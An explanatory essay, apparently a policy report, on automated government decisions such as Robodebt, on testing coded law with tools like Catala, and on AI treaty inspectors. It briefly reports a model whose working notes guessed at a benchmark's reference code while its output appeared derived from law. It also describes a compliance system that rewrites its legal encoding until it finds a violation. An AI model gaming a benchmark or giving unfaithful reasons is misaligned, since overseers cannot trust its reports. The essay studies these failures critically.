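The ruling matters because a public body's program can decide people's rights just as a regulation does, and citizens can read regulations. Reading the code would expose faults in the program itself, such as a mistyped threshold or a missing exception. But Robodebt's decisive instruction was in a staff manual, so releasing only the code would have left out the most useful document.

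Stewart proposes letting people test a system instead of reading it. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the program, change some inputs and see whether the result changed. The organisation would have to use the version that made the original decision. If changing an irrelevant detail altered the outcome, the person could appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

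Recalculating the result with different inputs would have been revealing in both scandals. An Australian could have moved all the year's earnings into the months before the benefit began and seen that the averaged figure stayed the same. A Dutch parent could have lowered the amount paid from €11,300 to €11,000 and seen a €10,000 allowance disappear. Neither result would have proved that the rule was unlawful, but demonstrating an absurd result makes a much better complaint than saying only that the figure looks wrong.

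Suspending collection during a dispute would remove much of the pressure to give in. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia do this unless a law expressly allows collection to continue. That would not have protected Amato's refund, because she could not dispute a debt she had never heard of. The agency should also have to confirm that a person has received notice before it seizes anything. Some people would dispute debts just to delay payment, but the agency could charge interest to those who lose. The Royal Commission also wanted to restore a six-year limit on legal proceedings to recover welfare debts, so that recipients would be treated like other debtors.

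To stop officials from ignoring tribunal rulings, the Royal Commission wanted Services Australia and the Department of Social Services to have systems for bringing important rulings to senior officials' attention. It also wanted Services Australia's lawyers to be trained on when to recommend an appeal and on their duty to give due regard to tribunal decisions, and it wanted the tribunal's successor to publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions.

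These measures would make it harder to claim ignorance, but a department could still read a ruling and continue as before. A stronger rule would require the department, within a fixed period of perhaps 60 days, either to appeal or to apply the decision to every similar case. The same duty should apply when the department drops a case whose central argument concerns a general method. Tribunal members make mistakes and disagree, so one ruling should not automatically end a national program. An appeal would address this and produce a public decision from a more senior body. Of all the remedies, this one would probably have shortened Robodebt the most, because the correct answer already existed in 2017.

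An independent auditor could look for faults without waiting for a complaint. To be useful, it would need the power to demand documents, since officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Royal Commission therefore recommended legally requiring agencies to help with the Ombudsman's investigations and strengthening the Ombudsman's power to obtain information. The Dutch experience suggests that agencies should also have to answer an auditor's findings by a deadline, because the Dutch National Ombudsman described the harm accurately but did not stop it.

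### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Agencies often reply that people who know how a system works will learn to evade it. This is a serious argument about how officials choose whom to check. If a benefits office announced that it examined only claims above €8,000, dishonest claimants would ask for €7,900.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules that determine what someone owes. People are supposed to know those rules, and adjusting their behaviour to meet them is complying with the law. If knowing a rule lets people obtain money that the law did not intend them to have, the government should correct the rule, since some people will discover it anyway. Knowing about Robodebt's averaging would not have helped anyone hide income. At most, it might have led people to send in payslips, which the department said it wanted.

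Keeping criteria secret does not always help prevent cheating, even when they only determine whom to check. The Dutch risk model used nationality as an indicator, and applicants could not easily change their nationality to avoid being flagged. Publishing that indicator would have given cheats very little help and exposed the discrimination years earlier.

Stewart would limit each person to 50 test queries, and points out that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 without helping people to cheat. The limit would protect a model with dozens of interacting inputs, but not a simple threshold. By halving the range each time, a person can locate a cut-off between €0 and €10,000 to within €10 in ten queries. Stewart therefore proposes that, for fraud detection, licensed representatives or regulators do the testing on people's behalf. It seems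 reasonable that the public should see the rules for liability, while an auditor with full access should see the signals that trigger a check.

### Australia's promised law

Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions in early December 2026, more than three years after the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider one. Brookes writes in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that the government agreed in 2023 to consider a consistent legal framework, and accepted that it should improve transparency and offer clear ways to seek review. Public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025).

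In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to regulate automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes the bill as a way to carry out the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation and auditing.

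The bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating decisions and to give meaningful explanations afterwards, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX. It would also generally forbid automating discretionary judgments, create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. OPAX's summary mentions no duty to suspend debt collection during a dispute or to apply a ruling to similar cases, the protections Robodebt's victims most lacked.

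By late November, the bill was still at the start of its second reading. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

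Parliament has passed narrower changes more quickly. The *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which deals with bodies such as the Ombudsman, is in force, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament took eight days in September 2026 to pass a law on payments from the later Robodebt class action.

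## Can better coding or language models prevent these errors?

Better coding methods can prevent many mismatches between a law and its software, and language models can make it much faster to turn the law into code. Neither helps much when the people who check the code misread the law in the same way as the people who wrote the code.

### How far careful coders disagree

Programmers have to make legal choices even when they automate a speed limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti presented an experiment on this at Stanford in April 2013, which they had run with Lisa Shay and John Nelson of West Point. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, using speeds that a sensor had recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one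 for every reading above the limit. Results still varied, though less, in a subgroup that worked from a legally reviewed specification.

A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so the law never had to define where one offence ends and the next begins. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that a sensor produces a continuous stream of readings, so the programmers in the experiment had to decide whether a run of them counted as one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver speeds for five minutes, the driver could get one ticket or 300.

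Coders with legal training disagree too. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders encoded Australia's Copyright Act. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms. Agreeing on definitions is sensible, and Witt and colleagues later built a validation method on it, but it only makes the versions consistent, because coders who agree on a wrong definition will all encode the same mistake.

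*Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes a 2020 audit by Escher and Banovic of "Do I Qualify?", a website that told people in Pennsylvania whether they were likely to be eligible for five public benefits. Escher and Banovic wrote their own screening program, a second encoding of the rules, from the state's eligibility handbook. They then generated test households from census data and compared the two programs' answers. For subsidised child care, the website predicted that every test household was ineligible, although at least 4.6% of them were potentially eligible.

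An overall accuracy figure could have hidden this fault. If 4.6% of households were eligible, a tool that always answered "no" would be right 95.4% of the time but wrong for every eligible household. The audit also depended on Escher and Banovic reading the handbook correctly, and on the handbook matching the law.

In Colorado's benefits system, programmers invented conditions as well as filling gaps. Citron's 2008 article describes, for example, a rule that denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another rule denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. Errors like these are fairly easy to catch if each rule has to cite its legal basis, because there was no provision to cite.

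### Catala: writing code beside the law

Merigoux and colleagues designed their programming language, Catala, after studying how French agencies build legal software. An agency's lawyers write a detailed specification and its programmers turn that into code, often without looking at the statute again. In interviews at one agency, staff said the specification was often unclear, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

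With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. The lawyer doesn't need to program and can object as soon as the code departs from the law.

The language also follows the way statutes are organised. A law usually gives a general rule first and adds exceptions later, sometimes in a different act. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, a paper on testing Catala programs, use a simplified income tax as an example. In pseudocode, it looks like this:

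```
tax rate = 20%
exception if income is $10,000 or less: tax rate = 10%
exception if there are 3 or more children: tax rate = 15%
```

A family with an income of $9,000 and three children meets both exceptions, and the law in this example has no rule for which one prevails. In many programming languages, a chain of "if" statements would apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, and people might not realise that the programmer had settled a legal question. A Catala program stops with an error instead. A lawyer then has to choose between the exceptions, perhaps in favour of the taxpayer, and the programmer records the choice in the code.

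This care takes time. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15% of the American tax section on home sales. They also encoded the 27 articles on French family benefits, compared their results with the government's online simulator, and found no differences. They discovered the error in the official software only when they read its source code, which left out a rule that exempts families with one child in overseas territories from the income cap.

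Lawyers can learn to read Catala quickly, but they may still miss mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law graduates with no programming experience a program in which the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison, as when "at most" replaces "at least". After a short question session, seven graduates said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but the other five were ready to certify a program with a serious mistake, although they were French students reading American tax law.

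### Generating test cases

Programmers who write tests by hand tend to miss unusual combinations of facts. CUTECat searches for them automatically in a Catala program, as follows.

1. It runs the program on an arbitrary household and records every condition that the household met or failed along the way.
2. It reverses one of those conditions and asks a solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of logical constraints, for a household that fits the new combination.
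3. It runs the program on that household, and repeats the process until it has tried every route through the code or runs out of time.

For the tax example, Goutagny and colleagues report four cases.

| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Tax of $0 |
| $0 | 3 | Error: both exceptions apply |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | Tax of $2,000 |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Tax of $1,500 |

The tool found the conflict without being given the correct amount of tax for anyone. It can also find situations that no rule covers, and calculations that would crash the program. Goutagny and colleagues ran it on an encoding of French housing benefits, and it produced 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time.

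Most tests, however, produce an ordinary-looking amount, and a person has to check whether it is correct. At one minute per test, checking the housing benefit tests would take a lawyer more than 3,100 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The tool also only partly supports date calculations, which is a problem for laws with many deadlines.

### Comparing related cases

Testers can also check relations between similar cases, as in the earlier example of a blind and a sighted taxpayer. With help from legal and tax experts, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 such relations for American income tax and tested OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, on tens of thousands of random cases. They found, for example, that the program failed to check some conditions for the earned income credit, which married people who filed separately could not claim.

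The relations themselves go out of date. One uses the income above which a married couple loses that credit, $56,844 for 2020 and $57,414 for 2021. If a tester forgets to update the figure, the test will check the software against the previous year's law.

A relation of this kind could have exposed the error in Robodebt. The worker in the simplified example earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and then spent 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Under the fortnightly test, an extra $1,300 earned in the first half should not change the debt. But averaging adds $50 to every fortnight, which raises the false debt from $2,275 to $2,600. A lawyer could have written this relation in one sentence without knowing any real person's correct entitlement. But the lawyer would have had to start from the statute, because the increase was correct under the department's manual.

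### What a proof establishes

Formal verification goes further than testing because it can prove mathematically that a program gives the answer its specification requires for every possible input. But a program that meets its specification will still misapply the law wherever the specification differs from the law. Nobody can prove in the same way that the specification matches the law, because the law is a text that people have to interpret.

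A proof that code meets its specification therefore does not show that the specification matches the law. If Robodebt's code had been fully verified, it would have made no arithmetic errors, but it would still have averaged annual income.

The proof behind Catala is even narrower. Merigoux and colleagues used about 3,500 lines of proof code to prove that a central step in translating Catala into ordinary programming languages is correct. This protects agencies from some faults in their tools, but it doesn't show that a particular Catala program reflects the statute. Goutagny and colleagues acknowledge that translating a legal text into code requires interpretation and can be wrong.

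Jespersen and colleagues raise the more radical possibility of making the program itself the official law. The program would then match the law by definition, but people may refuse to accept the results. Crafa gives the example of the Ethereum blockchain, where many users held that a program's code was the whole contract. After an attacker exploited a flaw in a program called TheDAO, that principle implied that the flaw was part of the agreement, and the Ethereum community changed the blockchain rather than accept this. A legislature that enacted code would face the same pressure the first time the code did something nobody had intended.

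### Language models as programmers

Language models have made it much easier to produce a first draft of code from legal text. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn 13 American state laws on data breaches into Python structures, nearly all of which compiled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote from French tax law was syntactically valid. These figures measure whether a computer can run the code, which is a weak guide to legal accuracy, since Robodebt's code also ran but misapplied the law.

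Resemblance to an expert's version is also a poor measure. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, tested language models on a Dutch environmental and planning act, using 95 decision models that people had built by hand. Telling the language model in advance what inputs and outputs the rules needed made the structure of its decision models 37% to 54% more similar to the human versions. But similar structure did not guarantee the same outcomes. Two programs can look almost identical yet decide many cases differently because of one misplaced "or".

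Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two encodings reached different decisions. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common for a useful comparison, about half disagreed in at least one situation. This is a strict standard, since a single odd situation counts as disagreement. The models were also given only the provision, without the definitions, guidance or case law that a lawyer would consult.

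One disagreement concerned a system, sold to police forces, that sorts people by race from their facial geometry. Four models' encodings of the EU's AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it. The provision has an exception that mentions law enforcement, and the encodings differed on whether police could use it for any biometric data or only for data they had acquired lawfully. Legal commentators also disagree about the wording. A more capable model would not necessarily resolve this, because the text allows both readings and somebody with authority has to choose between them.

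Other disagreements were plain mistakes. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms they had no chance to negotiate. It treats a term as not negotiated if the business drafted it in advance, and a business that claims a term was negotiated must prove it. Kimi K2.5 treated the business's failure to prove this as an extra condition for protection, so its encoding gave consumers less protection. The comparison exposed the error because two other models had encoded the rule correctly.

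Ambiguity is a wider problem for this approach. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that its system for turning policy documents into rules produced results close to human ones, but warns that vague or context-dependent wording can make the rules incomplete or incorrect. A model asked for code will usually write some even when the source text is unclear, whereas a person can ask what the text means.

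### Testing models' code against real records

Most of this research grades a model's code against answers from someone who has read the same law, so a model can score well by misreading the law in the same way as that person. Bae therefore used an outside record, the annual reports in which Korean listed companies state whether they are small or medium enterprises. That status brings tax and other benefits. The test covers 10,901 company-years from 2015 to 2023.

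Bae wrote a rule by hand from the legislation and had four language models write their own. The table gives Gemini 3.8 Flash's average results for each set of legal texts it received.

| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with company reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Main provisions for the correct date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
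| Wider selection, including transitional provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |

Measured against the company reports, the wider selection of law improved the model by 2.4 percentage points. In the middle column, the improvement is five points and the model looks almost perfect. Bae's own rule agreed with the reports only 89.1% of the time, so part of the model's improvement came from reproducing Bae's reading more faithfully, including where it was wrong.

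The remaining 11% are not all legal errors. Companies can misreport their status, and Bae's rule does not test whether a company is independent of larger groups, because the data did not cover ownership.

Exceptions made a large difference for some companies. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the notes at the end of the amending decree, where a reader of the main text would miss it. For the companies it covered, rules that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote with the wider selection of law agreed with 93.5% of the 2015 reports, compared with 34.8% for rules written without that selection. But the benefit was uneven, and Bae found no way of supplying the law that was better for all four models.

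Models sometimes reached the right result for the wrong legal reason. A program written from the current law gave these companies a three-year grace period under a different provision. Its answers matched the correct results until 2017 and then began to diverge, so the program would have passed a test that covered only the earlier years.

Outside records are a better check than a programmer's own answers, but they show what people did rather than what the law required. For example, a program that applied the Dutch all-or-nothing reading would have matched the benefits office's past decisions very well.

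### Language models that apply the text directly

An agency could also give a language model the statute and the person's file instead of writing the rules as code. The model could then read a doctor's letter or a parent's explanation that has no field in a database. But it might also assume facts that are not in the file.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) asked models whether a legal text implied a statement, contradicted it or left the matter open. Models that worked directly from the text often answered that it implied the statement when it left the matter open. In another test, models translated the texts into formal logic for a solver, which concluded far more often that the matter was open.

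This tendency is dangerous in enforcement. Suppose a file shows that someone had a job from January to December and earned $13,000. The file does not establish that the person earned anything in August. A model that treats the earnings as steady would repeat Robodebt's mistake, even if nobody had programmed it to average them.

Models can also apply the wrong version of a law. Bae cites research by Huang and colleagues on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time the Civil Code took effect. All nine models in the study were strongly biased towards the newer law. An agency that uses a model to examine old debts would need to supply the rules from the right period and check that the model had used them.

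A model may also give a different answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions, the average fell to 85.8%.

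These were everyday questions, not legal ones, and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the gap may be smaller for written files. But legal cases are usually harder than everyday questions, which could make it larger. Either way, an agency should measure consistency separately, because a single-try score cannot show whether two people with the same facts would receive the same decision.

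None of these studies tests whether models follow the letter of a law or its purpose when the two conflict. The EU's rules on rest for truck drivers contain an example of such a conflict. Jespersen and colleagues point out that a driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week afterwards, but the rule sets no earliest date. Read literally, it would let a driver count extra rest from three years earlier. A program that followed the wording would accept this, while a model might reject it as absurd.

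The law's purpose is harder to apply when the driver took the extra rest only one week early, to prepare for a busy period. Jespersen and colleagues think this fits the spirit of the law, but they also note that people cannot store up sleep, so resting early may defeat the law's aim. A model instructed to follow the law's purpose would have to apply one of these views, and might apply different ones to different drivers.

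### Fixed code or a model's judgement?

Fixed code treats like cases alike, and a lawyer can inspect it before it affects anyone. It also repeats any error in every similar case, which makes its errors widespread but traceable. Code handles amounts, thresholds and deadlines well, but it handles unforeseen hardship badly because a programmer must anticipate each circumstance.

A model can take such circumstances into account, but its errors are harder to trace. It can have a consistent bias, such as the preference for newer law, and also vary unpredictably from one file to the next. An agency could reduce the variation by freezing the model's version and removing the randomness from its answers, so that identical files should get the same answer. But two people in the same legal position never have identical files, and a difference in how they describe their situation could still affect the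 result.

A model's stated reasons do not solve this, because they may not reflect how it reached its answer. One response in Bae's study included working notes that guessed at the benchmark's reference code. A reader who saw only the finished program would have assumed that it came from the law. A court can test whether the legal justification given by an agency's model is sound, but not whether it was the real basis for the decision.

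Fixed code is the better choice for calculations. An agency gains little by having a model work out the number of days in a suspension, and it loses the ability to check every case. Context matters more when officials decide whether an excuse was reasonable or a penalty is appropriate. A model might help an official find the relevant facts, but its inconsistency is a strong reason not to let it impose the penalty.

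### Combining the two

The most promising way to combine language models with coded law is to have a model draft the code and people approve it before it runs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that, as models improve, entire legal systems could eventually be converted into programs this way. The final program would be as consistent and open to inspection as any other. How much work this saves depends on how much of the draft lawyers have to check, and they may check less carefully once the drafts are usually right.

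Using Vernie and Grabmair's method, an agency could ask several models to encode the same provision, find the situations where the results differ, and have a lawyer decide how the provision applies in them. This would be particularly useful before parliament passes a law, when legislators could still fix an ambiguous exception.

In another arrangement, a model extracts the facts from documents and fixed code applies the rule. Even if the code calculated correctly, a misread payslip would still produce a wrong debt. The agency should let the person affected correct the extracted facts before it decides anything.

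Some designs introduce new dangers. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial cases in which a model encodes the law and the facts, and a solver checks whether they contradict each other. If they do, the system reports a violation. If the solver finds no contradiction where one is expected, the system rewrites the encoding until a violation appears. That may be reasonable for reconstructing a case whose outcome is already known, but in live enforcement the system would be changing its encoding of the law until it found the accused guilty.

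A safer use of a model's judgement is to let it delay penalties but never impose them. When fixed code flags someone's payment for cancellation, a model could read the file and send the case to an official if it finds signs of illness, homelessness or a trivial shortfall. A mistaken referral would take some staff time. The model would miss some people whose cases deserved review, so officials would still need to make the decisions that the law leaves to their discretion.

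### Are several copies of a model independent checks?

An agency might ask three copies of a model to decide each case and accept the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in 0.725% of cases.

Copies of the same model are unlikely to be that independent, because they have the same training. Suppose instead that four of the five percentage points come from a misreading that all the copies share, and only one point from random slips. The vote would remove nearly all the random slips and none of the misreadings, leaving about 4,030 wrong decisions out of 100,000. The agency would have paid for three decisions per case and reduced its errors by only about a fifth. It might also trust the results more, because the copies would usually be unanimous. Bae asked each model for three versions of each rule in separate conversations,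 and the three were often nearly identical.

The disagreements in Vernie and Grabmair's study suggest that models from different companies make better checks. *Closing the Loop* notes that researchers outside law have achieved 99% soundness by comparing several formal versions of the same text. But different models can still share an error. In the consumer law example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 disagreed about the burden of proof, yet both wrongly treated advance drafting as the only way a term could count as not negotiated. Comparing their encodings would not have revealed this error.

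Giving the checkers different material may matter more than using different models. If three models from three companies had worked from Centrelink's staff manual, they would probably all have averaged Deanna Amato's income. Suppose instead that two copies of the same model had checked her case, one using the manual and the other using the Social Security Act and her fortnightly reports. The second should have found no basis for a debt of $2,504.42, and an official would have had to explain the difference.

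## How could the same failures arise in an AI inspector checking a treaty?

An AI treaty inspector could fail as Robodebt did, because its designers would also have to encode a rule that other people wrote and choose data to represent the facts the rule mentions. No treaty relied on such an inspector in late 2026, but researchers have proposed several designs and built some of the parts. The main attraction is secrecy, since a government might let a machine examine files it would never show a rival's officials if the machine revealed only whether it found a violation. That secrecy would also make a mistaken finding hard to contest.

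### What researchers have proposed and built

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest design. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, but the business does not want to show anyone its code. They agree on a language model, a question and two permitted answers, "YES" for a violation and "NO" otherwise. The model reads the code and the database, and both sides receive an alert only if the answer is "YES". The model must also be stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of what it has read. The model would be acting as a treaty inspector if the two sides were rival governments.

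Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that two countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test each other's AI models and release only a non-sensitive result. They estimated that such a bot was one to four years away, and warned that it would have to be competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system. Data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that let someone prove later that a record has not changed, without revealing the record now. A neutral data centre that both sides had inspected would then run the agreed checks on the full records. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious work could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable.

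Another proposal, *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), describes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Each agent would first consider whether its plan was legal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that a model can soundly decide legal questions. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss arbitration bodies and special rules of interpretation that might help.

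The hardware for keeping data private during such checks already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations, using the kind of protected computing that some leading AI chips now offer. Harack considers this good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

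*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working inspector, a prototype that answers questions about a confidential document while hiding the sensitive parts. Without protection, hostile questions extracted sensitive text from three small models between 57% and 100% of the time, and the full system reduced this to about 1%. The protected models' answers scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely their wording matched the reference answers. Larger models would probably do better, but a treaty would need far more reliable answers.

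The prototype also produces an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that a particular program ran on particular data. This would stop either government from secretly replacing the inspector with a different program, but it would not reveal a misreading of the treaty, because the hardware would still sign the statement if the program encoded the treaty incorrectly.

### A monthly cap and a quarterly average

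Suppose a treaty limits each party to 10²⁵ computing operations a month from 1 February. Data centres report their totals every quarter, so the inspector's designers divide each total by three and compare the result with the cap, which is the same method as income averaging.

State A performs 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in May and none in April or June. State B performs 1.5 × 10²⁵ in January, before the treaty takes effect, and 0.9 × 10²⁵ in each of the next two months. The table gives the amounts in units of 10²⁵.

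| | First month | Second month | Third month | Average | Inspector's finding | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, April to June | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | Complied | Violation in May |
| State B, January to March | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Violation | Complied |

The inspector fails to flag State A, which exceeded the cap by 140%, and accuses State B, which obeyed the treaty from its first day. A treaty-following agent using the same rule would have let State A go ahead in May.

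Careful negotiators could still end up with this rule. Monthly figures reveal more than quarterly ones, since a rival might infer from a sudden peak when a country trained an important model. Both governments might therefore prefer coarse data for security reasons, whereas Centrelink averaged incomes largely to save staff time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes devices on a data centre's network that would provide better records by linking each computation to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran.

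If the treaty applied throughout a quarter, the quarterly total can sometimes show whether a state complied. A total above 3 × 10²⁵ means that at least one month exceeded the cap, and a total of 10²⁵ or less means that none did. A total in between, such as State A's 2.4 × 10²⁵, is consistent with both compliance and violation. State B's 3.3 × 10²⁵ would normally prove a violation, but the treaty did not apply in January, and any amount of the total could have come from that month. The inspector should have answered "cannot determine" in both cases and asked for monthly figures.

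An inspector with the correct rule will also make some mistakes. Suppose it checks each of 400 data centres 25 times a year, or 10,000 checks in total. If nearly all the centres comply and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it will make about ten false accusations a year. If there is also one real violation a year and the inspector always catches it, ten of its eleven accusations will be false. Mass checks of benefit records have the same base-rate problem. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 95,000 for the inspector to have a 90% chance of making no false accusations in a year.

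Human reviewers who could see the records would catch most of these mistakes, but none of those caused by the averaging rule if they used the same rule.

### Iraq and the burden of proving disarmament

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council openly placed the legal burden of proof on the accused. Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and required it to accept their destruction under international supervision. The embargo on Iraqi oil would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. The Council had good reasons for this, because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and hidden a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors.

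Iraq then made the burden almost impossible to meet. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. Until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. When Iraqi officials later said truthfully that they had destroyed the chemical weapons, they could not prove it, and the world had little reason to believe them.

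In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to fully declare its weapons programs within 30 days, and Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. In January 2003, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix described them as unaccounted for, and warned the following month against concluding that they existed.

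The United States and Britain based their case for war partly on Iraq's failure to account for its weapons and partly on their own intelligence. They invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, a mission set up by the invading governments, reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign that production had resumed.

This sequence began like the benefits cases, in which a mismatch between records led to a demand for papers that the accused no longer had. But Iraq had itself destroyed the evidence and had lied for years, so suspicion was much more reasonable than in Deanna Amato's case. The mistake was to treat the lack of evidence that the weapons had been destroyed as good evidence that they still existed.

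Obstruction was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Harack and colleagues cite research suggesting that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that wanted to attack his regime. A leader who had disarmed would have had the same fear. Governments that run military AI in their data centres would have a similar motive for keeping inspectors out, whether or not they had broken a treaty.

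The general difficulty, according to Harack and colleagues, is that a government can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but would need a great deal of evidence to prove it lacks one. The finite number of advanced chips helps somewhat. Suppose State B's declared chips can perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month, and it can prove that chips responsible for 0.7 × 10²⁵ of these stayed switched off throughout February. Its other declared chips can then have performed at most 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations that month. State B still cannot prove that it has no undeclared chips, so the treaty should say how much evidence on that point is enough.

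### Can a state rebut a one-word accusation?

Suppose the inspector sends only the word "violation" to both governments. State B checks its records, finds 0.9 × 10²⁵ for both February and March, and replies that it complied. State A cannot see those records, so it has to decide whether to trust a machine that both sides approved or a rival with an obvious motive for denying the charge. State B could settle the matter by handing over its computing logs, but the inspector was meant to make that unnecessary. State B would also have to guess which logs mattered, because it does not know that the inspector counted January.

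State B has an important advantage over a benefits claimant because it already holds its own data. If both governments have a copy of the inspector's code, State B can rerun it, get the same average of 1.1 × 10²⁵, and probably find the mistake in an afternoon.

That would not work if part of the inspector were secret. Harack gives two reasons why a government might hide its tests. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a government that knows the questions in advance could train its model to pass them. Both are good reasons when the inspector examines how a model behaves, but they don't apply to the computing cap. As with the rules on what a benefit claimant owes, a government that uses its knowledge of the check to stay within the cap is complying, provided the inspector counts correctly.

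Giving the two governments different reports would remove most of the conflict between keeping State B's computing secret and letting State B contest a finding. State B already knows the details of its own computing, so the inspector could tell it which article it had allegedly broken, at which site, in what period and by how much, while State A received only the word "violation". State B could then choose what to disclose in its defence. Disclosing that the average for January to March was 1.1 × 10²⁵ would reveal very little, and both governments would see at once that January should not have counted.

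Secret evidence has caused trouble in nuclear inspections too. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), discusses intelligence from governments that insist on anonymity. The agency cannot independently verify this intelligence. Rauf says such material can justify asking questions, but the agency needs further evidence before it acts. The same limit would suit a finding based on secret tests.

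### How nuclear inspectors handle doubt

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. An error in one source may therefore conflict with another source. Robodebt's officers also had two sources, but their manual required them to disregard the one that contradicted the average.

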